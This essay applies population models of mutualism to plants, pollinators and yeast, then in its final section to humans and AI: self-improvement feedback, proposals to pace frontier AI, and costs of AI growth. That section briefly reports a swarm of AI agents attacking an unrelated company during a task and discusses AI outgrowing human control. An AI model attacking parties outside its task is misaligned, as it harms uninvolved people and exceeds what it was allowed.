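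The atamisque result warrants some caution because it rests on 157 flowers from five shrubs. Morris and colleagues also varied the number of visits by leaving some branches uncovered for longer, so visits were not randomly assigned. They did not establish what harms the heavily visited flowers. Visitors may damage the ovary, which sits exposed on a stalk, or bring in yeast. In a preliminary study, nectar from visited flowers was more likely to contain yeast than nectar from bagged ones.

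They could measure one cost directly. Bumblebees often rob bluebells by chewing through the base of the flower to reach the nectar, without touching the stigma. For the same number of ordinary visits, robbed flowers mostly produced fewer seeds. The gap narrowed as ordinary visits increased, which may explain why Morris found no cost of robbing in an earlier experiment that left flowers open to insects for their whole lives. This cost is therefore largest when pollinators are scarce, so it does little to limit a plant that has many.

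Morris and colleagues also searched for other experiments that varied the number of visits or how long insects could reach a flower, and remarked that surprisingly few had manipulated the visits. In ordinary pollination mutualisms, the benefit most often leveled off, and the next most common result was a straight-line rise over the range tested. In a study of a tropical plant visited by beetles, the benefit peaked in one of two years. Both studies of figs, whose pollinators' larvae eat seeds as the senita moth's do, found a peak.

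This supports diminishing returns more than it supports any particular formula, and it is limited evidence about populations. A bluebell flower can ripen at most four seeds, so its curve had to level off somewhere. The equations describe how a whole population's growth rate responds, which is several steps away from a seed curve for one flower. For example, if a plant sheds some flowers to feed others, some of one flower's gain comes from its neighbours' losses.

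Uneven visits also lower the curve. Suppose a flower's success is 1 − e^(−V/2) after V visits. If every flower gets four visits, average success is 86 per cent. If half get eight and half get none, the average is still four visits, but average success is 49 per cent. A curve measured on single flowers therefore overstates what a plant gains from a given number of bees unless the bees spread their visits evenly.

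Nearly all of these experiments measured single flowers, and they measured only the effects on the plant. To calculate whether a pair is near the threshold b1b2 = a1a2, an ecologist would also need the benefit to the pollinators and the self-limitation of both species. Morris and colleagues suggest separating the plant's costs from its benefits by fully pollinating flowers by hand and then letting insects visit them. The insects can then only do harm, so the drop in seed production gives the cost curve.

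### Two yeast strains that feed each other

Microbes in the laboratory allow experiments on whole populations. In *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding*, Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues (2016) used two strains of baker's yeast engineered to depend on each other. One cannot make the amino acid tryptophan and overproduces leucine, and the other does the reverse. The researchers grew the strains in small wells, separately and together, and each day moved a tenth of every culture into fresh medium. A strain had to divide about 3.3 times a day to maintain its population.

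Alone, the strain that needs tryptophan survived only with at least 2 micromolar of it in the medium, and the strain that needs leucine required 32 micromolar. Together they survived on 1 micromolar of tryptophan and 8 of leucine. Hoek and colleagues then varied the two amino acids at a fixed ratio, from none up to 200 and 1,600 micromolar, and compared each strain's density in company with its density alone. From the poorest medium to the richest, the pair went through seven regimes:

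1. both strains die out
2. each needs the other
3. only one needs the other
4. both can live alone but do better together
5. one gains and the other loses
6. both do worse together than alone
7. the faster-growing strain drives out the other

The genes and the amino acid exchange they cause stayed the same throughout. A partner that is valuable when the medium lacks the amino acid it secretes becomes a competitor for sugar and space when the medium already supplies that amino acid.

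A simple model predicted this order. With X and Y for the densities of the two strains and s for the amino acids in the medium, the strain that needs tryptophan grows at the per-capita rate

(Y + s)/(Y + s + 0.12) × (1 − X − Y) − 0.5

The fraction is the saturating benefit of an amino acid that both the medium and the partner supply. The second factor is the shared room for growth, and 0.5 is the daily dilution. A few cells alone can grow only if the fraction exceeds 0.5, which requires s above 0.12. Together, the strains persist down to about s = 0.09. At s = 1, the fraction is already 0.89 without a partner, and a partner at a density of 0.3 raises it only to 0.92 while taking up nearly a third of the room.

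The fit is good evidence that mutual benefit depends on supply, but not that saturation keeps these populations finite. Hoek and colleagues assumed the saturating fraction and did not measure growth against partner density. The factor 1 − X − Y would also stop growth if the benefit were linear, as in the obligate pair above.

The experiment showed both a threshold and a stable equilibrium in an obligate mutualism. In the poor medium, Hoek and colleagues started 48 cultures with different total densities and different proportions of the two strains. The proportions quickly became equal. Cultures that had started dense enough then grew slowly to the equilibrium, while those that had started too sparse or too lopsided died out. In a rich medium, the total density settled quickly, but the proportions were still changing after five days.

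As the medium becomes poorer, one eigenvalue approaches zero and the total takes longer to recover from a small loss. This slower recovery is a warning sign that a linear pair close to runaway growth does not show.

These two strains are almost the same organism, so they compete for everything except the two amino acids. When Hoek and colleagues reduced the strains' overlap in their model, both gained under a wider range of conditions. Partners as different as a plant and an insect should switch to competition much less readily.

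### Whether densities are enough

The two-species equations in the earlier sections leave out the chemicals, flowers and food that pass between partners. Momeni, Xie and Shou (2017), in *Lotka-Volterra pairwise modeling fails to capture diverse pairwise microbial interactions*, tested whether such equations can describe microbes that influence one another through chemicals. They simulated pairs of species together with the chemicals, then tried to reproduce the population changes with equations that contain only the two species' densities.

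In one of their cases, species 1 releases a chemical that speeds up the growth of species 2. If the chemical is a reusable signal, its concentration soon becomes proportional to the density of species 1, and the saturating formula matches the full simulation. If species 2 consumes the chemical, the formula works for some combinations of growth rates and starting densities, but others need a different equation. Revilla's formula for shared food suggests that this is because the benefit depends on how many recipients are using up the supply, whereas bN/(1 + hN) contains only the density of the partner.

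Momeni and colleagues used simulations so that they would know the true mechanism exactly. This rules out measurement error as an explanation for the failures, but the test involved no living cultures. They note that Lotka–Volterra equations have had successes, including a correct prediction that two strongly cooperating populations exchanging essential nutrients would settle at a steady ratio.

Mustri, Duan and Pawar (2025), in *Accuracy of the Lotka-Volterra model fails in strongly coupled microbial consumer-resource systems*, simulated microbes that leak part of what they consume, which others can then eat. They derived a linear Lotka–Volterra approximation for each community and measured its errors. The approximation was usually accurate when microbes leaked little. From a leakage of about 20 per cent, the errors varied widely, especially if the species ate similar foods. Estimates of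 leakage in real cultures range from about 5 to 60 per cent, so many natural communities probably lie in the unreliable range. Communities also appeared less stable in the approximation than in the full simulation, and took longer to recover from a disturbance.

Mustri and colleagues attribute the failures largely to the assumption that resources settle much faster than populations. The same assumption turns Revilla's flower equation into a saturating benefit. It is safe for a tree whose flowers last a few days, but much less safe for bacteria, whose numbers can change as quickly as the chemicals around them.

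## Mutual benefit among many species

Most flowers attract several kinds of insect, and most pollinators visit several kinds of plant. In the linear model, each additional partner brings a population closer to runaway growth, so species with many partners need weaker links to avoid it.

### The threshold with several partners

Let every species have the same r and a, and let each have c partners that all help it equally, with benefit coefficient b. If all species start at the same density N, they stay equal, and

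dN/dt = N(r − aN + cbN)

Growth stops at N = r/(a − cb), which is a possible density only if

cb < a

With one partner, this is the two-species condition for identical partners. With three partners, each link must be weaker than a third of self-limitation.

Suppose r = 1, a = 0.01 and each species has three partners. If b = 0.003, the partners' combined benefit is 0.009 and every species settles at 1,000. If b = 0.0035, the combined benefit is 0.0105, and populations that start at 100 become infinite after about three years. In the next table, b stays at 0.003 and the number of partners varies.

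| Partners per species, c | b must stay below | Density at which all settle if b = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 143 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 250 |
| 3 | 0.0033 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | runaway |

The condition does not depend on the total number of species. Four species that all help one another have the same threshold as a thousand species with three partners each.

Real species differ in how many partners they have, and this strongly affects stability. Suppose one generalist has k specialist partners, each of which gets help only from the generalist. The pair condition b² < a² then becomes kb² < a², because the generalist gets back a share of its help through every specialist. With b = 0.003, nine specialists settle at about 680 each and the generalist at about 1,950. With twelve specialists, all thirteen species grow without bound, although they average fewer than two partners each. With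 the same b, a community in which every species has three partners settles at a stable equilibrium.

The linear model is bounded for any set of facultative partners if, at some combination of densities, each species' self-limitation exceeds the benefit it receives. Such a combination exists exactly when the matrix of benefit coefficients, each divided by the recipient's self-limitation, has a largest eigenvalue below 1. This eigenvalue is cb/a when every species has c partners, and √k × b/a for the generalist and its k specialists.

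### Why competition tolerates stronger links

Goh's 1979 analysis established the stability conditions for two mutualists and also covered larger communities. He found that with three or more species, a smaller range of coefficients gives a stable equilibrium under mutualism than under competition.

With two species, mutualism and competition have the same stability condition, b1b2 < a1a2. With three identical species, a simultaneous rise in all three can destabilize mutualism, because each then receives extra help from two others. Stability therefore requires 2b < a. Under competition, a simultaneous rise corrects itself, but one species can gain at the expense of another. This gain fades as long as each species harms each competitor less than itself, or b < a. With a = 0.01, competition is stable for b below 0.01 and mutualism only for b below 0.005. At b = 0.007, three competitors settle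 at about 42 each, whereas three mutualists that start at 100 each become infinite after 15 months. With a hundred species that all interact, the limit for mutualism is 1/99 of the limit for competition.

The mutualistic range also lies entirely inside the competitive one. If a group of mutualists satisfies the condition for bounded growth, any equilibrium with all species present will still be stable after some or all of the benefits are replaced by harms of the same size. This is because self-limitation already exceeded the combined benefits, and the combined effects of the other species can be no larger after the change. The comparison assumes that benefits and harms are equally large, which need not be true of real species.

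### What a modeller holds fixed

Goh's result concerns how often mutualism is stable, which is separate from how quickly a mutualistic community recovers from a loss. Mutualism can speed up that recovery.

Suppose ten facultative species all benefit one another, with r = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.001. Each species' nine partners contribute a combined benefit coefficient of 0.009, so each species settles at a density of 1,000 instead of 100. The Jacobian then has two distinct eigenvalues. Disturbances that affect all species equally fade at rate 1, as they would without mutualism. Differences between species fade at rate 11, faster than without mutualism, because each row of the Jacobian is multiplied by the species' own density, which mutualism has raised tenfold.

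Suppose a disease kills 100 individuals of one species. Within a few months, the other nine species have helped it recover to about 10 below its original number, while each of them has declined by about 10. All ten species then recover at the slower rate.

If all the species have the same r, the slow rate is always r. When every density falls by the same percentage, the help each species receives and its own crowding fall by that percentage too, and the densities return at rate r. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, no other disturbance fades more slowly if all the species help one another. Any equilibrium where facultative mutualists all have positive densities is therefore stable.

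This argument assumes that every species can live alone and that a positive equilibrium exists. The second assumption is hard to meet in a large community. If 100 species all help one another, b must stay below a/99, and uneven links make a positive equilibrium harder to obtain.

The conclusion changes if the modeller fixes the densities instead of r. Suppose each of the ten species must have a density of 100, whatever b is. With b = 0.001, r must be 100 × (0.01 − 0.009) = 0.1 to balance the equations, and the community recovers ten times more slowly. With b = 0.0012, r must be negative, and the equilibrium becomes an unstable threshold between extinction and runaway growth. Studies that fix the densities, or leave them out of the matrix, therefore conclude that mutualism destabilizes communities. With either method, stability is lost at cb = a. Fixing r better describes adding a pollinator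 to a meadow, because a new bee does not reduce the plants' ability to grow alone.

### When instability does not mean extinction

In *Will a large complex model ecosystem be viable?*, Rudolf Rohr, Louis-Félix Bersier and Roger Arditi drew equilibrium densities and interaction coefficients at random, then chose each species' r to make those densities an equilibrium. For every community size from 10 species to 250 or more, they built 1,000 communities, moved each slightly away from its equilibrium and simulated how the populations changed.

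When the links were a random mixture of help and harm, every equilibrium was stable in communities of fewer than about 50 species, and none was stable in very large communities. When an equilibrium was unstable, some species went extinct and the rest persisted, with more survivors in larger communities. In the version with a density ceiling of 1,000, the links among the survivors were more positive on average than those in the original community. When every link between species was harmful or absent, the number of survivors never rose above about 60 to 70.

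In communities with only positive links, either all the species survived or nearly all of them died out, about equally often. The way Rohr, Bersier and Arditi constructed the communities probably explains the even split. A species at density 1 with thirty partners, each adding 0.1 to its growth rate, needs r = 1 − 3 = −2 to stay at that density. Most species in a large community of this kind are therefore obligate mutualists, and the simulations start them almost exactly on the threshold between extinction and runaway growth. A small random disturbance is as likely to lower their densities as to raise them.

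The survivors grow until they reach the ceiling. Rohr, Bersier and Arditi count this as persistence, as Vandermeer and Boucher do. They compare it to an endangered species with a positive growth rate, which is also "unstable" but which conservationists would welcome. Their results come from simulations, and they found the same patterns when they varied the share of species that interact and the spread of the interaction strengths.

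### Communities with random links

Nobody can measure every coefficient in a community of hundreds of species, so physicists draw the coefficients at random and ask which outcome is typical for a given average and spread. These models have three main outcomes, which physicists call phases. In the first, all starting densities lead to a single equilibrium. In the second, the community has many possible end states, and the starting densities determine which one it reaches. In the third, called unbounded growth, populations grow without limit.

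Patil and Altieri (2026), in *The role of nestedness and saturating feedback in bipartite ecological systems*, summarize the linear case in which every species interacts with every other. Each link weakens as the number of species rises, so their combined effect stays comparable to self-limitation. If the two species in each pair have independent effects on each other, the single equilibrium becomes unstable when the variance of the combined effect exceeds 2, in units where self-limitation is 1. A more mutualistic average and a wider spread lead to unbounded growth.

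Real species interact with only a few others. Machado, Valigi and colleagues (2025), in *Local equations for the generalized Lotka-Volterra model on sparse asymmetric graphs*, studied networks in which each species has exactly three partners, chosen at random. They set r and the carrying capacity to 1 and write the average interaction strength as μ, with benefits counted as negative. If all interactions are equally strong, each species settles at an abundance of 1/(1 + 3μ), which is possible only if μ is above −1/3. This is the condition cb < a with c = 3, and it holds exactly for any number of species.

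Machado and colleagues relied on simulation when the links varied. They drew the coefficients from a normal distribution, independently in each direction, so a species could help a partner that harmed it. For each point on the boundary between phases, they simulated 10,000 networks from ten different initial conditions. When the average link was positive or neutral, increasing the variation took the community directly from a single equilibrium to unbounded growth. The community had many possible end states only when most links were competitive. It tolerated less variation as the average approached −1/3, and none at −1/3.

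They counted a setting as unbounded growth if at least one species grew without limit in more than half of the networks. This boundary moved towards a smaller spread as they added species, and Machado and colleagues suggest that with infinitely many species any variation might cause instability. A likely reason is that a bell curve has no upper limit, so the more links a community has, the greater the chance that some small group of neighbours has links strong enough to cause unbounded growth by itself. This is much less of a worry for a finite community with links of limited strength.

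The definition matters because some species in a sparse network can grow without bound while others settle, as *Generalized Lotka-Volterra model with sparse interactions* (2025) describes. In a fully connected community, all species behave alike when growth becomes unbounded. The paper's model adds random births and deaths and assumes that linked species affect each other equally. In its simulations of 128 species with slightly competitive links on average, widening the spread of link strengths led directly from one equilibrium to unbounded growth, whereas a fully connected community first passes through the phase with many end states.

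Strong mutualistic links can also make densities extremely unequal without making them infinite. *Griffiths phase emerging from strong mutualistic disorder in high-dimensional interacting systems* (2025) describes a model in which very strong links are exponentially rare, yet the equilibrium densities can follow a power law, with very dense species far more common than under an exponential distribution. The linear model magnifies differences between species here much as it magnified small differences in b near the two-species threshold.

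*Sparse Interactions Reshape Stability in Random Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) gives a map of the stable and unstable regions for sparse networks that is exact in the limit of infinitely many species. Its exactness does not extend to the shift with community size that Machado and colleagues saw in simulations with at most a few thousand species at the boundary.

### Saturating benefits with many partners

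The proof that saturation bounds two populations also works for any number of species, but the bounds depend on whether partners share one maximum benefit or each have their own. Ten bee species that pollinate the same flowers share one maximum, because a flower needs a limited amount of pollen. A bee, a root fungus and an ant guard each help a plant in a different way, so their maximum benefits add up.

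The next table gives the density at which identical species settle when r = 1, a = 0.01, b = 0.0035 and h = 0.01.

| Partners per species | Linear benefit | One ceiling shared by all partners | A separate ceiling for each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 119 | 119 |
| 3 | runaway | 128 | 165 |
| 30 | runaway | 134 | 1,059 |

If all partners share one ceiling on benefits, adding 29 partners raises each population by only 15 individuals. If each partner's benefit has its own ceiling, populations stay finite but grow with the number of partners, so a species with many kinds of partners needs some other limit to keep its density realistic.

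Saturation does not guarantee a single equilibrium when links vary. Zenari, Ferraro and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Lotka-Volterra systems with quenched random interactions and saturating nonlinear response*, added a saturating response to the random model. They derived the distribution of densities for the phase with one equilibrium and showed that saturation suppresses unbounded growth. Their simulations also had a phase with many end states, where densities either fluctuated chaotically or changed little, depending on how similar the effects of two linked species on each other were.

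Patil and Altieri studied a community closer to plants and pollinators. Species compete within each group and help species in the other group, and the total help to each species has one ceiling. Let X be the total linear benefit to a species. The saturating benefit is X/(1 + s|X|), which cannot exceed 1/s. Write μβ and σβ for the average and spread of the combined competition, and μγ and σγ for those of the combined benefit. With μ = μβ − μγ and σ² = σβ² + σγ², the single equilibrium is stable if

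σ²[1 − 4s(σγ/σ)²(μγ/μ)] < 2

The formula is an approximation for small s and applies only when competition outweighs benefit on average, so that μ is positive. In one of the paper's examples, μβ = 4, μγ = 2, σβ = 0.5 and σγ = 1.68, which gives σ² = 3.07. Without saturation, this community has many end states. By the formula, it has a single equilibrium once s exceeds about 0.095. At that threshold, the ceiling on the benefit is about ten times a species' growth rate when rare, so fairly mild saturation is enough.

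Their calculation assumes infinitely many species, and its predicted distributions of densities matched those in simulated communities. More species survived when saturation or the average benefit was stronger. However, the ceiling applies only to help between the groups. The strength of competition within a group follows a bell curve, so a few "competitors" help each other, with no ceiling. A wide enough spread in those strengths could still produce runaway growth.

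### Does a nested network help?

Networks of plants and pollinators are often nested, meaning that the partners of specialists are a subset of the partners of generalists. A bee that visits only one plant species usually visits one that many other bees also use. Ecologists have often expected nestedness to help communities persist, but according to Rohr, Saavedra and Bascompte (2014, *On the structural stability of mutualistic systems*), stability analyses and simulations had not produced a unified answer about how the arrangement of links affects persistence.

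Patil and Altieri argue that nestedness has no stabilizing effect of its own. They generated networks that differed in the average number of partners per species and in how unequally those partners were divided between generalists and specialists. Raising the average made the networks more nested and let more species survive. Raising the inequality also made them more nested, but fewer species survived. A study that compared more and less nested networks without separating these two causes could therefore find that nestedness either helps or harms survival.

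They then simulated the model on real networks from the Web of Life database, a record of which species interact. For each network they also built randomized versions in which every species kept its number of partners. Of the real networks that were more nested than their partner numbers implied, 56 per cent had lower survival than the randomized versions. This is close to half, so it is evidence that nestedness does not help, but only weak evidence that it does harm. The simulations used random link strengths, so the result could change if real strengths vary systematically between specialists and generalists.

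A calculation for plants whose pollinators adjust much faster than they do may explain why nestedness matters so little. Plants that share pollinators affect one another through them, which reduces the average competition between plants but increases its spread. In the calculation, the larger spread makes the community less stable. The effect depends on the total number of shared partners, whereas the usual measure of nestedness averages the fraction of partners that species share, so a specialist with one partner can raise that average as much as a generalist with thirty.

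Patil and Altieri illustrate the difference with one constructed network, in which they swapped links between species without changing how many partners each species had. About 12 per cent of the possible swaps increased nestedness and reduced total overlap, which stabilized the community. Another 48 per cent increased both and destabilized it.

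## What bounded mutual benefit between humans and AI would require

In the ecological models, two mutualists stay at finite densities if each limits its own growth and the benefit levels off in at least one direction. Both requirements carry over to people and AI systems. By definition, mutualism also requires that AI do people more good than harm, and continue to do so as it grows. Someone has to be able to check each requirement, which starts with deciding what to count.

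### Measuring the two sides

Running compute, the processing that chips devote to AI at a given time, is a steadier measure of AI density than the number of running copies. Copies differ in how much computing they use, and a firm can start or stop thousands of them in minutes. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a model of natural selection among AI systems, mention that OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. Counting models is worse than counting copies, because a firm can run one copy of a model or a million. Running compute is also what AI systems compete for, as plants compete for light.

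A chip that runs a better model gets more done, though. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, account for this by multiplying compute by a power of the model's capability, measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Under their range of exponents, one index point is worth 16 to 35 per cent more chips. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so by this estimate the difference is worth 11 to 120 times as many chips. That range is too wide for estimating a coefficient, but it shows that AI's effective density can grow a great deal without any new chips.

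Measuring humans by population size would miss most of what matters. For example, a treatment that gave everyone ten healthier years of old age would hardly change the birth rate. A better measure of the human side is an index, H, of people's welfare or productive capacity, set at 100 for the level they would reach without AI. Welfare and productive capacity can diverge, since a firm may produce more while its staff work longer for the same pay. Most of the evidence concerns output, which is easier to measure than welfare.

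In return, people supply AI with chips, electricity, data and research. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI firms' revenue grows about threefold a year, but that outside investors pay for most of their spending. Part of this support therefore depends on investors' expectations and could shrink quickly if those changed.

### Whether people's gains level off

The most detailed evidence comes from programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. The next table gives the combined effect of all three.

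| Stage of the work | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks because people still review the code and decide what to ship. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which means that one is a poor stand-in for the other. Suppose a stage's output is

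(½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where x is the AI-assisted input and h is human effort. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, and the equal weights are only for illustration. With h fixed at 1, doubling x raises output by 21 per cent, multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 per cent, and no amount of x does better than that. This is a saturating benefit, in which a reviewer's time plays the part of a bee's handling time.

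The evidence for a ceiling is decent, but the ceiling may move. Autocomplete raised releases by 10 per cent and the agents that work alongside developers raised them by 20 per cent, so the limit on autocomplete's gains did not apply to the agents. If AI took over reviewing too, h would no longer limit output. Demirer and colleagues also compared adopters with non-adopters rather than assigning tools at random, and their data exclude software that firms write for internal use.

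The evidence of benefit is even weaker for consumers. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of four marketplaces. The data are not enough to tell whether the new apps are poor or people need time to find them.

Outside software, the measured gains are small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. A saturating curve is also low at its beginning, so small gains don't show that the benefit has levelled off. Output measures may also miss part of the benefit. Experiments that ask people how much money they would want to give up chatbots imply that users gain considerably more than AI firms earn.

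A proper test would give randomly chosen firms or households very different amounts of AI and measure finished output, income and health. By the rule that compares the exponents q and θ, the mutualism could stay bounded even if the gains had no ceiling. For example, they could grow as the square root of AI's density, provided that AI's self-limitation grows in proportion to that density.

### Limits that AI's growth can loosen

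Limiting AI's own growth is the hard part. When people's gains from AI level off, the feedback between people and AI cannot drive runaway growth, but AI might still grow without limit by itself. An aphid population cannot make plants produce more sap, whereas AI can help design chips, write software that uses them better and earn money to buy more, so its self-limitation may weaken as it grows.

Suppose AI has r = 1 and no help from people, and its self-limitation coefficient falls with its density A as 0.01/(1 + kA).

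| k | Most that crowding can subtract from growth, per year | AI on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no maximum | settles at 100 |
| 0.005 | 2 | settles at 200 |
| 0.01 | 1 | never stops, and adds nearly 100 a year in the end |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | never stops, and grows exponentially at nearly 0.5 a year |

Chips, electricity and capital are the obvious limits at present. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. These trends cannot both continue indefinitely, because the largest training runs would need 1.2 to 1.5 times as large a share of all chips each year. Cunningham and colleagues expect that power, capital or the size of the economy may constrain computing in future. Local opposition already constrains it to some extent, and stopped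 at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Still, a chip stock that more than triples every year is far from its carrying capacity.

Meanwhile, AI is doing more of the work of building AI. *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before early 2025, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher there spending almost nothing a day on coding agents in February and about $600 in late August. Neither figure measures progress, and Demirer and colleagues found that a 17-fold rise in lines of code yielded 1.3 times as many releases, so an eightfold rise in code could correspond to a modest gain in research. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a more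 direct comparison, in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's staff 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, against 50 per cent for the models of 2025.

Can such feedback sustain itself? Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up with no growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs. In their model it requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

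- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They take both to triple every year, so the ratio is 1.
- the proportional rise in research effort that one more index point of capability brings about.
- the index points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, which they estimate at 6.5.

For the product of the three numbers to exceed 1, the unknown middle one therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. They estimate it from Anthropic engineers' own report that Claude makes them four times as productive, spreading that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives 9 per cent per point and a product of 0.56. The product works like q in the two-species model, so if the strengths stayed constant, the feedback would multiply the progress due to outside inputs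 by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, but would not take off on its own.

The answer is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, rather than the threefold they used, when one counts the whole process of making a model. Putting these figures into their formula gives the following products.

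| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | If AI makes researchers twice as productive | If four times |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The value in the bottom right-hand corner is past the threshold, but it is probably too high, since research effort has grown faster than threefold now that coding agents do some of it. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by such agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a July note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, two of the paper's nine authors called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a substantial acceleration. Their central estimate is still the best available reason to think the loop is weaker than 1, though they expect it to strengthen.

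A loop above 1 may not stay there. Suppose two steps of a training process each use half of the compute, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any compute, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. Research may also get harder faster than AI gets better at it, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how this can end a period of self-amplification. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that energy, the rate at which firms can run experiments, and human decisions could also slow the loop.

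The acceleration might also be narrow, making AI better at optimizing algorithms but not at the broader tasks people pay for. AI's density would then grow faster while its benefit to people stayed the same.

It would be evidence of lasting self-limitation if independent researchers estimated the product every year from firms' own records and it stayed below 1 while AI did a growing share of the research. Firms do not publish most of the data needed for this, such as how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. The warning signs are also poor, because a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it speed up, according to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. The linear pair of mutualists similarly gives no warning near its threshold.

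### A limit set by choice

People could limit AI deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that the industry do so. He gave two reasons: AI's ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company unrelated to their task. He proposed that AI firms give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that firms and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that they then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

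On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined what a law might contain, including two elements that would affect growth. One, described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which firms could not use a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. The other would let regulators block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing, but has not proposed values for the thresholds.

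These two rules have different effects in a population model. A wait slows growth, which in the linear model delays a runaway but does not prevent it. A 90-day wait limits self-improvement to about four generations a year. Growth to infinity in finite time requires ever shorter generations or ever larger steps, so if the size of each step is limited, a minimum wait allows exponential growth at worst. The thresholds are closer to self-limitation because they become more restrictive as capability rises.

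Amodei's argument for slowing down rests on what developers would do with the time. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the failures that matter. Researchers can now study deception and cyberattacks in existing models, and he thinks "an extra year or two" before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and has begun to work with embedded evaluators. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company's share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors did not punish the delay, though one morning's trading is limited evidence.

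Delay can also do harm, as Amodei concedes in recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw it as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei's plan does keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed pacing but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that firms could withhold new capabilities instead. Withholding them would limit what the public receives from AI without slowing the self-improvement loop.

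Others think the plan is too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that risk reports and audits would have any real force and writes that evaluators are not getting the full access the firms promised. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi reports that the computer scientist Boaz Barak believes people can keep control, but only if the rate of progress is capped, and that Barak knows no good way to set a cap.

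Any voluntary limit is weak because the firms that set it would profit from loosening it, and would profit more as AI became more capable. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, a fraction of what Amodei wants the law to require, and he presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He also says self-regulation is not enough. Pacing would count as self-limitation if outsiders confirmed that a firm had held back a model it could have sold, and rivals had to do the same.

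### Costs that outgrow the benefit

Even if both limits held, people could end up worse off. Suppose AI at density A adds a saturating benefit to the growth rate of H and subtracts a cost that rises in proportion to A:

0.012A/(1 + 0.01A) − 0.004A

The benefit cannot exceed 1.2 per year, but the cost has no upper limit. They are equal when 1 + 0.01A = 3, or A = 200. With r = 1 and a self-limitation of 0.01 for people, H would settle at the following levels if A stayed fixed.

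| AI density A | Benefit | Cost | Net effect | Level at which H settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 73 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 121 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 100 |
| 400 | 0.96 | 1.60 | −0.64 | 36 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

People do best when the amount of AI is about 73, and above 200 they would be better off without AI. The ceiling on the benefit does not prevent this harm, just as it does not protect an ant-plant that has too many ants to feed.

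Limiting A protects people. In this example, AI also has r = 1 and gains 0.012H/(1 + 0.01H) from people. The next table varies only AI's self-limitation.

| AI's self-limitation coefficient | AI settles at | H settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 83 | 121 |
| 0.01 | 163 | 109 |
| 0.005 | 299 | 70 |
| 0.0025 | 460 | 14 |

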